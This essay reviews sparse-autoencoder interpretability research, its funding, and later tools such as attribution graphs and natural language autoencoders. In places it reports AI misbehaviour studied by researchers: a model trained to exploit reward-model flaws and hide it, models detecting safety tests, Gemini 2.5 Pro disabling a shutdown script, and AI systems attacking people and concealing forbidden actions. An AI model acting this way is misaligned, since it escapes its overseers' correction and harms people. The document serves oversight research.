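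A linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data well. A probe using about 20 SAE features fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team suspected that the SAE had been trained on too few conversations, so they trained it further on chat data, which closed only about half the gap.

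One of DeepMind's measurements partly answers Marks's objection that even a perfect SAE might not make a better classifier than a linear probe. DeepMind trained probes on the SAE's full reconstructions, with no limit on the number of features, and compared them with probes trained on the original activations. The probes on reconstructions scored only 0.002 lower on familiar kinds of prompt, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The SAE's reconstruction had therefore lost information that helped probes recognise new forms of harm. Training the SAE on chat data reduced the gap on unfamiliar prompts only to 0.039.

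A better objection, from a commenter under the DeepMind post, is that Gemma's concept of harmful intent might be closely related to the benchmark's but not identical. A probe trained on the benchmark would learn the benchmark's version, while an SAE might correctly find Gemma's. In that case, a fairer test would be to predict what the model does, such as whether it will refuse a request after reading part of it. The SAE might do better on that test, but someone building a filter for harmful requests would still want the probe.

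### Neurons as a baseline

Neurons are another simple alternative, since they are already part of the model and need no extra training. The evidence on whether features beat them is mixed. Kantamneni and colleagues cite work by Chaudhary and Geiger in which neurons separated geographical facts in GPT-2 better than SAE features did. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a later comparison by Fereidouni and colleagues in which features were more specific to one concept than neurons were.

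Arora and colleagues found that neurons match SAE features for tracing a model's computation. The second post by Shone and Dunlap, who worked in Anthropic's fellowship program, compares neurons with trained tools for detection and steering. If they performed equally well, neurons would be preferable because they need no training. But that result would not show that neurons match probes or prompts, which have already outperformed SAE features at these tasks.

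### Looking for something nobody has defined

All these comparisons start with a concept that someone has already named, but the best evidence for SAEs comes from work where researchers did not know what they were looking for.

In June 2025, OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* used an SAE to investigate why a model fine-tuned on bad answers in one narrow area, such as insecure code, can start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. The researchers produced this behavior in GPT-4o and looked for features that had become more active after the fine-tuning. They then steered the model with the leading candidates to see which ones affected the behavior.

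In ordinary text, the most influential feature fired on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them behave better. This suggests that fine-tuning had strengthened a kind of character the model had already learned from its training text. A researcher using a probe would have had to guess this explanation first, then collect dialogue from such characters to test it.

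Once a behavior was known, simpler methods could still find a direction that controlled it without an SAE. In the same month, Soligo, Turner and colleagues took a misaligned version of an open model, Qwen2.5-14B, and subtracted its average activation on good answers from its average on bad ones. Removing the resulting direction suppressed the bad behavior, even in versions fine-tuned on different data. The SAE added a list of other texts in which the same direction was active, and hence an idea of what the direction meant.

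The auditing game in Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025) comes closer to a test of discovery. Researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, using methods that included SAEs, conversations designed to make the model reveal the problem, and searches through its training data. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed.

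This shows that SAEs can help auditors find a hidden flaw, but not how much they helped, because the three successful teams had the training data as well as the model's internals. Marks, who worked on the game, later said that semantic search, which finds documents by meaning instead of exact wording, had proved a good baseline. It doesn't require access to the model's activations. Marks took this mainly as a sign that researchers need interpretability of any kind less often than they had thought, since the training data was easier to understand without it than expected. Auditors without access to the training data could not use semantic search in this way.

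Anthropic has since used features to examine models before release. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, launched in September 2025, its researchers looked for features whose activity on scenarios designed to provoke bad behavior had increased over the course of training. Many of the features that increased most represented fake or suspicious content, which suggested that Claude was increasingly recognizing the scenarios as tests. When the researchers suppressed representations of this kind, Claude misbehaved somewhat more often in some of the tests. Good behavior in a safety test is less reassuring if it depends on the model detecting that it is being tested.

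Here an SAE changed how a company interpreted its own results, which is a more practical achievement than anything in the 2024 papers. But the work was done by specialists with time to investigate, and the method is still laborious. Even a short conversation can produce thousands of feature activations, many of them about grammar or wording. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers narrowed these down to relevant groups using pairs of contrasting prompts, but still found the method unwieldy for whole conversations. In the same audit, they used a newer tool that describes activations in sentences.

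### How well the distinction holds

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* distinguishes finding unknown concepts from acting on known ones. This distinction fits the probing results and most of AxBench well, and it also fits the villain feature in GPT-4o.

While preparing data for DeepMind's project, Smith and colleagues looked at which SAE features best separated harmful from harmless prompts. One of the best seemed to respond to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before training any of the probes they reported, so the linear probe that beat the SAE was trained on data the SAE had helped to clean. They doubted that they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data by hand.

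However, discovery doesn't always need an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that seemed to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's but fired mainly on punctuation, because the AI texts in the dataset more often ended with a period. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, looked at where it responded most strongly, and reached the same conclusion. Another feature led them to sentences that a well-known grammar dataset had wrongly marked as correct. Logistic regression found such sentences too, although the feature was considerably better on the mislabelled examples. The auditing game is a third case in which a simpler method could have found what an SAE found.

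The other half of the distinction has exceptions too. Kantamneni and colleagues mention a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAE features were better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, the compact codes programmers use to search text. That target was well defined, but labelled examples were scarce. They were also scarce in Anthropic's seven steering cases, where features also did well compared with vectors.

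The availability of labelled data explains these exceptions better than whether the concept is already known. If someone can easily collect a few hundred good examples, a probe or a difference of averages will usually work well enough. An SAE has a better chance when examples are scarce or nobody knows what to collect. But scarcity alone isn't sufficient, since SAE probes did not beat simpler methods in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests with very little data.

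Marks thinks the most promising cases are ones where the concept is known but no data can isolate it. Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering unanticipated problems, and most of the rest to cases like these. In one example from Marks's research, a classifier guesses people's professions from short biographies. Gender and profession always go together in its training data, so the classifier learns to use gender. A probe trained on the same data could not tell the two apart. But a person can read descriptions of the SAE features the classifier relies on and switch off the ones about gender, without any additional labels.

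One of the DeepMind researchers doubted that such problems would be common in practice, since anyone willing to put that much effort into interpretability could collect better data instead. The example was also easier than it looked, because deleting gendered words from the biographies worked well. Marks accepted that this gave less reason to expect the method to work on harder problems, where no list of words would capture the concept, but still thought that almost no other technique would have a chance on them.

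## Did the 2024 results draw in researchers and money?

Research on SAEs grew quickly during 2024, and a startup that sells interpretability raised more than $200 million between 2024 and early 2026. The papers on Sonnet and GPT-4 probably helped. But the growth in research began months before either came out, and the investors who explained their decisions mostly talked about interpretability in general and the people they were backing.

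### Why the results attracted attention

Before May 2024, anyone who took up SAEs risked spending a year on a method that might only work on tiny models. In October 2023, Neel Nanda wrote in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* that he was excited about the potential of SAEs and wanted to see "how well they scale". Templeton and colleagues removed much of the risk. They wrote that they hoped their plausibly useful features would "encourage future work" on whether the features really were useful. Their open questions included which features activate during jailbreaks, and which activate when a model is trained as a sleeper agent, meaning that it behaves well until something triggers it.

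The result also became shorthand for the whole field. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, summarizes mechanistic interpretability as having extracted more than 34 million interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet. Most of those features were dead, so someone choosing a research topic from that summary would overestimate what Anthropic had achieved.

OpenAI's paper made the result more credible. Gao and colleagues used a different model and training method, so the success with Sonnet was unlikely to be specific to Claude or to Anthropic's method. But they did little to endorse Anthropic's work. They cite the Sonnet paper in their first sentence, among studies showing the "great promise" of SAEs, and then say that earlier researchers had mainly trained small SAEs on small models. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that past work "has not been shown to scale well", although Anthropic had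 published its 34-million-feature dictionary sixteen days before.

Sixteen days is also too short for OpenAI to have started the project in response. OpenAI had released SAEs for GPT-2 in March 2024, and Google DeepMind had published its Gated design in April. All three companies were therefore working on SAEs before the public knew whether the method would work on a production model.

Anthropic published the Sonnet paper on its own website without peer review, so readers had to take a lot on trust. It didn't post the paper to the preprint server arXiv until 28 May 2026, two years later. OpenAI's paper passed peer review at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, where Gao and colleagues presented it as a poster and a talk in April 2025, ten months after its release.

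Peer reviewers could not have checked the main result of either paper directly, because they had no access to the activations of Sonnet or GPT-4. Templeton and colleagues gave safety and competitive reasons for keeping Sonnet proprietary. OpenAI let anyone browse examples of GPT-4 features in an online viewer, but it released autoencoders only for GPT-2 small, so outsiders could not try a GPT-4 feature on their own text. An unknown research group making the same claims with the same limits on access would probably have convinced fewer people.

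Golden Gate Claude reached many people who would never read a paper about SAEs. It also clearly inspired at least one research project, the Eiffel Tower version of Llama. But steering a model with SAE features was not new to specialists. Templeton's team cites several earlier examples, including one that Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers published in April 2024.

### Open dictionaries and tools

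Outsiders who wanted to train or test SAEs had to use smaller open models. LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, keeps a list of posts on the subject, *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*. The dates of the posts show that outsiders had much of what they needed before the Sonnet paper appeared.

| Date | Release | From |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Training code and some trained SAEs for a one-layer model | Neel Nanda |
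| November 2023 | Exercises for learning to use SAEs | Callum McDougall |
| December 2023 | Several dictionaries and the code to train more | Sam Marks |
| February 2024 | SAEs for the residual stream at every layer of GPT-2 small | Joseph Bloom |
| March 2024 | Neuronpedia, an online platform for SAE research | Neuronpedia's developers |
| June 2024 | A suite of SAEs for GPT-2 small, with code and a feature viewer | OpenAI |
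| July 2024 | Early access to SAEs for Gemma 2 | Google DeepMind |

With these tools, a student could study features without paying to train an SAE, and code libraries such as SAELens made trained SAEs easier to load and use. Training was also getting cheaper. In August 2024, a LessWrong user posted instructions for training an SAE in under 30 minutes with 16 gigabytes of graphics memory, which some gaming computers have.

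Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope mattered most for later research. It covers every layer of the 2B and 9B Gemma 2 models, so outsiders no longer had to train hundreds of SAEs to compare layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators* (2025) cites it along with the Sonnet paper and OpenAI's paper. Those two papers showed what was possible on a commercial model, but only Gemma Scope gave researchers SAEs for a fairly capable model they could run themselves.

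Open dictionaries also let outsiders find faults in the method. AxBench, in which SAE features performed worse than simple prompting, used the SAEs Google had published. Outsiders could not have run such a test if Anthropic's dictionaries had been the only large ones.

### Posts, papers and training projects

The LessWrong list is also the most detailed record of how much people were writing about SAEs. By late April 2026 it contained 177 posts. The table counts all of them by six-month period, with one period set to begin on the day Anthropic published the Sonnet paper.

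| Six months from | Posts tagged "Sparse Autoencoders" |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2023 | 14 |
| 21 November 2023 | 34 |
| **21 May 2024 (Sonnet paper)** | **67** |
| 21 November 2024 | 34 |
| 21 May 2025 | 14 |

The number of posts doubled after the paper, but it had already more than doubled in the period before. The monthly rate rose only slightly, from about 10 in March and April 2024 (21 posts in total) to about 12 from June to October. Most of the rise had therefore happened by March, before Anthropic had published anything about features in Sonnet, which makes the paper look less important.

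The count treats a short question and a 30-page study as equal, and it depends on people remembering to tag their posts. At least one post about SAEs appears twice, and another tagged post argues that language models are probably not conscious. These flaws would distort the comparison only if they had changed a lot around May 2024. People may have tagged posts more consistently after April 2024, when the tag's description was written. If so, the real growth after the paper was smaller than the table shows.

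The titles give a rough idea of what people were working on. In the six months after the paper, eight titles mention GPT-2, Gemma 2 or Llama 3, which outsiders could download. Two mention Anthropic's paper, and none mentions GPT-4. Some people used SAEs for quite different tasks, such as writing radiology reports or predicting which YouTube thumbnails would attract viewers. They had presumably heard that the method works well, but the titles don't show whether they heard it from Anthropic's paper, a podcast or a colleague.

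Academic databases contain much less. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that a search for "mechanistic interpretability" on 17 April 2025 in Scopus, a large index of research publications, found 3 items from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. The search covered the whole field, not just SAEs. The annual count tripled in 2023 and grew about two and a half times in 2024, so the results show no sign of faster growth in the year of the Sonnet paper. LessWrong alone had 105 posts about SAEs in 2024, so Scopus clearly misses most of the field's work.

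MATS pairs people starting careers in AI safety with experienced mentors for a few months of research, so its projects are another sign of what newcomers chose to study. *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* reports that about a fifth of that program's final projects involved mechanistic interpretability. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 52% of scholars' presentations in the following program featured interpretability. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second counts presentations instead of final projects and covers all kinds of interpretability. The winter report came out ten days before the Sonnet paper, so interpretability was already a common topic at a leading training program by then.

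Citations are even harder to interpret. The first sentence of OpenAI's paper cites the Sonnet paper together with the 2023 papers by Cunningham's and Bricken's teams, and later papers often do the same. A researcher who took up SAEs because of the 2023 papers would still add to the Sonnet paper's citation count. The count might also be too low, since citation databases can more easily miss a paper that exists only on a company's website.

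University researchers produced enough work on SAEs to fill review articles. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) appeared in March, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a self-described critical survey, followed in October of the next year. The later survey cites two works on training SAEs with less compute, one of which reuses what an SAE has learned about one layer to train an SAE for another. This addresses a problem Templeton's team had stressed, that covering every layer of a large model would take too much compute. The survey also cites a paper whose title refers to extracting "millions of features" from Llama 3.1 8B, much as Anthropic had extracted millions from Sonnet. The Sonnet paper plausibly influenced these works, though Bricken's team had already worried about the compute needed for large dictionaries in 2023.

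The number of LessWrong posts fell sharply from November 2024. There were 12 in the last two months of the year combined, the same number as in October alone. Google DeepMind didn't announce that it was giving SAEs a lower priority until March 2025, so the announcement can't have started the decline, although the doubts behind it may already have been spreading.

### Goodfire and its investors

The largest publicly traceable investments went to Goodfire, a San Francisco company that builds tools for understanding and changing AI models. According to Longterm Wiki, it was founded in June 2024, the month after Golden Gate Claude. It raised $7 million later that year, $50 million in April 2025 and $150 million in February 2026, for a total of $207 million.

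Anthropic invested in Goodfire's April 2025 round, its first direct investment in another company, according to Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think*. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Amodei called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for turning neural networks into systems that people can understand and steer. He did not mention SAEs there, but in his essay on interpretability, published later that month, he called the Sonnet features a significant step forward. That essay makes Anthropic's investment the best-documented link between the Sonnet paper and outside money, though the link is indirect because Amodei's optimism came largely from newer work.

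SAEs did help Goodfire promote itself. Its announcement says that its researchers had pioneered advances "like Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)", and its chief executive, Eric Ho, discussed them as a breakthrough in Sequoia Capital's interview *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*. But the expertise predated 2024. Menlo Ventures, which led the April round, credits Lee Sharkey, by then at Goodfire, with pioneering the use of SAEs in language models. Sharkey wrote the Conjecture report of December 2022 with two other researchers.

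Goodfire's investors also cared about where its founders and staff had worked. Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures praised a "world-class team" from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Menlo presented Anthropic's investment as "a show of conviction". The big labs' reputation therefore helped Goodfire through both their former employees and Anthropic's money, and investors could value either without having an opinion about whether larger dictionaries find real concepts.

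By the time of the $150 million round, Goodfire had stopped pitching SAEs. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, which announces the round and a valuation of $1.25 billion, doesn't mention them. It emphasizes results, such as halving the rate at which a language model makes things up and finding a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease inside a medical model. In *Goodfire Raises $150M Series B to Advance the Frontier of AI Interpretability*, Work-Bench, one of the investors, attributes its investment to community and long-term conviction, and writes that it has known Ho for more than eight years and backed his previous company.

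OpenAI considered buying Goodfire in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported in November that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders had talked with Goodfire several times over the summer. At the time, OpenAI's staff were trying to work out how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The price under consideration was at least four times Goodfire's February valuation. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire reportedly refused because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways.

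This interest is poor evidence of demand for SAEs. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who argues that researchers can read a model's neurons without an SAE. If Altman had that work in mind, OpenAI was considering paying billions of dollars partly for an alternative to the method it had scaled up in 2024.

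OpenAI and Goodfire agreed to work together. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, lists Goodfire as one of four organizations that will examine OpenAI's models from inside the company. Goodfire's researchers will use its platform to look for problems during training, mainly for OpenAI's internal researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. The arrangement is at least a practical use of interpretability that an AI company has asked for, which was hard to find in 2024. However, the announced plan doesn't depend on SAEs in particular.

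### Money for interpretability and money for SAEs

It is also hard to tell how much philanthropic funders valued SAEs. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, named interpretability in a 2025 call for proposals, but researchers could answer a call like this with work on probes, circuits, SAEs or something else. Hendrycks and Hiscott worried that grantmakers' enthusiasm was deciding how much attention interpretability received. Testing this for SAEs would require counting the individual grants before and after May 2024 that paid for training or studying dictionaries.

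Public funding rounds also leave out what was probably the largest expense, the salaries and computing power that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind put into their own SAE research. None of these companies publishes what it spent. Total spending on SAEs could therefore have been much larger than outsiders can see, and it could have risen or fallen without affecting Goodfire's valuation.

In April 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team wrote on its research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread (2024), that it expected to keep growing substantially that year and the next. This was before Golden Gate Claude was released, so the public response can't have caused the plan. But the team was already training SAEs on large models and may have known that the Sonnet work was going well, so the results might have influenced its plans before they were published.

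### How much May 2024 can explain

The number of LessWrong posts rose from 14 to 34 over the two periods before the Sonnet paper, and then to 67 in the next period. If it had kept multiplying at the earlier rate, there would have been about 83 posts even without the paper, so growth at that rate would account for all 67. If it had instead risen by another 20, there would have been 54, which leaves 13 posts, about a fifth of the total, that the paper might explain. Two earlier periods are too few to tell which kind of growth would have continued.

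Even those 13 posts might have had other causes. The busiest month was July 2024, with 17 posts. By then Anthropic had released its paper and Golden Gate Claude, but OpenAI had also released its code and dictionaries, and that month Google DeepMind gave researchers early access to its SAEs for Gemma 2. These releases all came within about two months, so a count of posts can't separate their effects.

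Templeton's team says that the papers from Bricken's and Cunningham's teams had created "significant excitement" and a flurry of work. Their examples include attempts to fix shrinkage, SAEs for image models and for a model that plays Othello, and studies of what SAEs fail to find. Several of these projects appear in the LessWrong list between January and April 2024. People were already building the tools, testing the method on new problems and looking for its faults, and most of their work after May was of the same kinds.

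The paper could still have mattered a great deal by preventing a collapse in SAE research. If Anthropic had reported that SAEs produced nothing understandable on Sonnet, many researchers would probably have moved to other methods, and the number of posts might have peaked in April 2024. Keeping those researchers working on SAEs wouldn't necessarily have caused a visible jump in the numbers. This may be the paper's most important effect on the field, but no one can observe how many people would otherwise have left.

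Individual histories would be more informative than totals. Researchers who first wrote about SAEs after May 2024 could say what they had worked on before and why they switched. MATS could compare the topics applicants proposed in the months before and after the paper. For Goodfire, the founders' plans from the spring of 2024 would be the useful evidence. A company founded in June could have been a response to a paper published in late May, but most founders take longer than that to decide what to build.

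## Was the concentration on sparse autoencoders a mistake?

Google DeepMind lowered the priority of SAE research in March 2025, and by December 2026 Anthropic had also stopped treating fully decomposing a model as its main goal. A team may change course because its method has failed, because it has found a better one, or because more urgent work has come up, and these two teams had a mixture of these reasons. Their decisions therefore don't by themselves show that far fewer people should have worked on SAEs, though critics can read them as an admission of that.

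### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

The March decision applied only to SAEs. The Google DeepMind team went further on 1 December 2025, when an essay by Neel Nanda and seven colleagues gave up the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks. In the approach they call pragmatic interpretability, researchers start from a problem that matters for the safety of very capable AI, choose a task on current models that would show progress on it, and try the simplest methods first.

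Part of the reason was disappointment with SAEs, which still left a significant reconstruction error that showed no signs of going away. Larger SAEs captured concepts that smaller ones had missed, so interference between directions didn't fully explain the error. The team also found that most interpretability techniques struggled with large models carrying out long tasks. Models had also become more rewarding to study, because some now schemed, gamed their scores or detected that they were being tested.

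*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk Nanda gave the day after the essay came out, begins with Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's existing tests had found no misbehavior, because the model had become much better at recognizing them as tests. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, Sonnet misbehaved about 8% of the time. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Google DeepMind's team admits that in 2024 it would certainly have expected SAEs to make this kind of steering easier.

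The example shows that two years of work on dictionaries had not produced a better tool for a job that dictionaries were supposed to suit. It doesn't make SAEs look useless, since their features had helped reveal Sonnet's growing suspicion, and vectors built from so few examples had often failed in Anthropic's 2024 comparison.

Another of the team's examples needed no access to activations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving math problems in a simulated computer terminal and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied.

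The team still calls complete reverse-engineering "one bet among several". Three weeks after the essay, DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2, a second set of open dictionaries. Nanda has sounded more pessimistic in person. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability probably dead and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI models are thinking.

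### Anthropic's new priorities

A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had mainly tried to understand models fully, by splitting them into interpretable components and working out how these interact. Over the past year it had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying how models think at other levels of detail.

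Lindsey's reasons include three changes in the models and how people use them:

- Safety researchers now need interpretability to explain misaligned behavior, to catch it during training and use, and to predict how training will affect it.
- A model's written reasoning may be becoming a worse guide to what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.
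- AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

These reasons are weaker evidence against SAEs than DeepMind's reasons, because they would apply even if decomposition had gone reasonably well. The change does suggest that a complete explanation was still far away, since a team close to one would probably have wanted to finish it, but Anthropic had already said so in 2024.

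Anthropic's researchers also kept working on features, and in May 2026 they published early results on predicting which ones will steer a model. By October they were also improving a simpler tool, the Jacobian lens. It measures how small changes at one layer affect what the model computes later, averages this over many tokens, and uses the average to read out the concepts in an activation. As Anthropic explains, even the improved version is a single linear map for each layer, so it does not require training or labeling a dictionary with millions of entries.

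### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Some later tools grew directly out of SAEs. In March 2025 Anthropic used transcoders to trace how features lead to one another, which SAEs alone do not show. An SAE reconstructs an activation using a small number of active features. A transcoder also uses a small number of active features, but it predicts the output of a layer of neurons from its input, so it imitates a step of the model's computation. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from one layer and can add to the output of every later one, which helps when a model computes a concept over several layers.

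Researchers can then calculate how much each feature contributed to later ones and draw the result as an attribution graph. In the simplest case, the contribution of feature i to a later feature j is

fᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where fᵢ is the first feature's activation, dᵢ is its direction and eⱼ is the pattern that the later feature looks for. In the French recipe example, the French and cooking features both fire at 1.00. Suppose that a later layer has a pastry feature with the pattern (0.60, 0.80). French contributes 0.60 to it and cooking contributes 0.95. Their total, 1.55, is the pastry feature's whole match with the activation, so the graph would show that the model got to pastry mainly by way of cooking. In a real model, the signal also passes through attention, which moves information between tokens. Anthropic's method holds the attention pattern fixed at its values for that prompt, so each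 graph explains only one answer.

Attribution graphs are a good reason to think that work on SAEs was useful, since researchers built them from the same kind of sparse dictionary. But Arora and colleagues later did about as well with neurons, so the graphs may have depended more on the years of work on tracing computation than on the dictionaries.

### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) kept the autoencoder but used text in place of an SAE's dictionary. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of a language model. One receives an activation h and writes a short text about it. The other uses only that text to produce a reconstruction, ĥ. Training reduces ‖h − ĥ‖², the same reconstruction error as in an SAE.

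This error doesn't measure whether the text makes sense, so the two copies could in principle learn a private code. To discourage that, the Anthropic team first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of passages, written by Claude Opus 4.5, and later penalized the writing copy for drifting too far. After training on the summaries alone, the NLAs explained about 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and full training raised this to 60–80%. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so the copies were probably using the text's ordinary meaning.

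The team tried the method on a couplet that Anthropic had already studied with attribution graphs. The first line ends with "grab it", and the earlier study found that Claude Haiku 3.5 already represented "rabbit" as a candidate for the next rhyme at that point. The NLA's explanations suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 plans ahead in the same way. The researchers then edited an explanation to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and steered Opus with the difference. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

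NLAs also helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations showed that the model repeatedly represented the user as really being a Russian speaker, often before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

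The weakness of NLAs is that they make things up. Given a text about Korean royal records, an explanation named a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned. Readers can catch this error by checking the text, but they can't check claims about the model's thinking this way. The team trusts general themes more than details, and gives more weight to claims that recur over several tokens. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of DeepMind's essay, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to an explanation, so a monitor might hallucinate the thinking it is meant to detect.

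An SAE is more limited than an NLA but easier to check, because each feature has a fixed direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues relied on this when Opus 4.6 ignored a calculator that they had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The NLA's output suggested that Opus had worked out the answer beforehand and was referring back to it. An attribution graph built from SAE features supported this, showing that features for "ends with 91" were active before Opus called the calculator. SAEs also take less compute to run, since an NLA generates hundreds of tokens for each activation.

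### An auditing benchmark with baselines

The NLA team compared the two methods on an automated version of the auditing game from 2025. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Anthropic then trained Haiku to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide its reasons.

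An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated Haiku with different sets of tools. To succeed, it had to find the root cause, which was that Haiku knew about the biases as a documented phenomenon, and not just list odd habits. Another model graded the agent's reports, using rules that two of the researchers had adjusted until its grades matched their own on 22 reports.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding an SAE |
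|---|---|---|
| None | Success rose from under 3% to 12–15% | No reliable gain |
| Pretraining text, including the fake documents | No gain | No reliable gain |
| All the training data | Higher success rate | No reliable gain |

The success rates in the first row come from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers. The second row shows why a simple baseline matters. Agents that could search only the pretraining text often looked for "reward model" and found the fake study almost immediately. Agents with all the data did worse because they assumed the fault came from later training and mostly searched the data from that stage.

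The SAE found features for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea connecting them. The researchers trained both tools on general text without the fake documents, but the NLA had an advantage because it started as a copy of the altered Haiku, which had already learned about the Oxford study. In earlier work, agents had succeeded with SAEs trained on the documents. The comparison is realistic, since an auditor would have the suspect model and might not have the relevant data. However, it doesn't show that sentences are inherently a better way to describe an activation than features.

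The new method also failed at least 85% of the time without training data, and the result depended on the layer. An NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through Haiku mentioned particular biases but not the reward models behind them.

### What the researchers could have done instead

SAE research took the place of whatever the same people would otherwise have discovered. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full-time on reverse-engineering models. That includes people who study circuits or theory, so it is only an upper limit on the number working on SAEs.

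Too many people can work on a method even if it's a good bet. If each team had an independent 5% chance of a breakthrough, the tenth team to join would raise the overall chance of success by about 3 percentage points, but the fortieth would raise it by only 0.7. If the method can work only when models represent concepts as directions, and there is a 50% chance that they do, both increases halve. These figures are invented, but the pattern would hold for other small probabilities. Anthropic could have been right to try SAEs, while the fortieth team would have done better to try something else.

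Researchers had alternatives to sparse autoencoders. Linear probes had been available since 2016, and steering vectors took almost no computing power. The Anthropic group responsible for the Sonnet 4.5 audit had only five people, according to DeepMind's essay. If a few dozen researchers had spent 2024 testing methods like probes and steering vectors on safety problems, the field would probably have learned sooner where they work.

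But some of the work that now looks most valuable was not possible in 2024, even for someone who avoided SAEs. Researchers had predicted for years that models would recognize tests, yet they saw only minor signs of it before 2025. NLAs need language models that can learn to describe their own activations, and enough computing power to train two copies by trial and error.

The researchers also kept much of what they had learned. Subhash Kantamneni, first author of the study in which SAE probes failed to beat simpler ones, became one of the lead researchers on NLAs. The NLA team also includes Jeff Wu, who had managed OpenAI's work on the GPT-4 autoencoder, and Josh Batson and Sam Marks, who had both worked on SAEs at Anthropic. Their experience makes up for only part of the effort that went into the earlier research, because they might have learned similar skills from other projects.

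### How quickly the negative results came

DeepMind's announcement came in March 2025, seventeen months after *Towards Monosemanticity* and ten months after the Sonnet paper. That is a quick correction by the standards of academic research, and most of the researchers who made it had worked on SAEs themselves. DeepMind published results that made its own earlier work look less valuable, and Kantamneni's team had hoped SAEs would win. Researchers protecting a favorite method would have been slower to publish such papers or would have left them to outsiders.

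Still, the comparisons could have started sooner. Training a probe takes very little computing power, and from February 2024 on, anyone could download SAEs for GPT-2 small. A poor result on a model that small might have convinced few people, since SAE researchers could have answered that larger models would have better features. That answer was much weaker after July 2024, when outsiders began to get access to SAEs for Gemma 2. By then, Casper had also published a list of suitable tests. So the avoidable delay was probably closer to half a year than to seventeen months.

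DeepMind's team now checks exploratory projects for progress after about two weeks, and recommends finding a practical task that can confirm the result. Its early work on SAEs would have failed this check, judging by how little the team felt it had learned.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that a rule like this has its own drawback. Researchers who study a model's internals have to compete against methods that skip that work, so only projects that beat a baseline survive, whether or not they explain anything. Lindsey's way of working gives the objection some support. According to DeepMind's essay, he finds objective tasks useful for confirming a result at the end but not particularly helpful along the way, and researchers on one project he supervised spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before they found something. DeepMind calls his team unusually successful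 at such work, but adds that the team can study new models before almost anyone else, so it has more to discover by chance.

Even so, postponing a baseline for two months in an exploratory project does less harm than postponing it for a year across a whole field. Researchers could have kept training SAEs while comparing them with probes, and the comparison would have helped newcomers decide whether to join.

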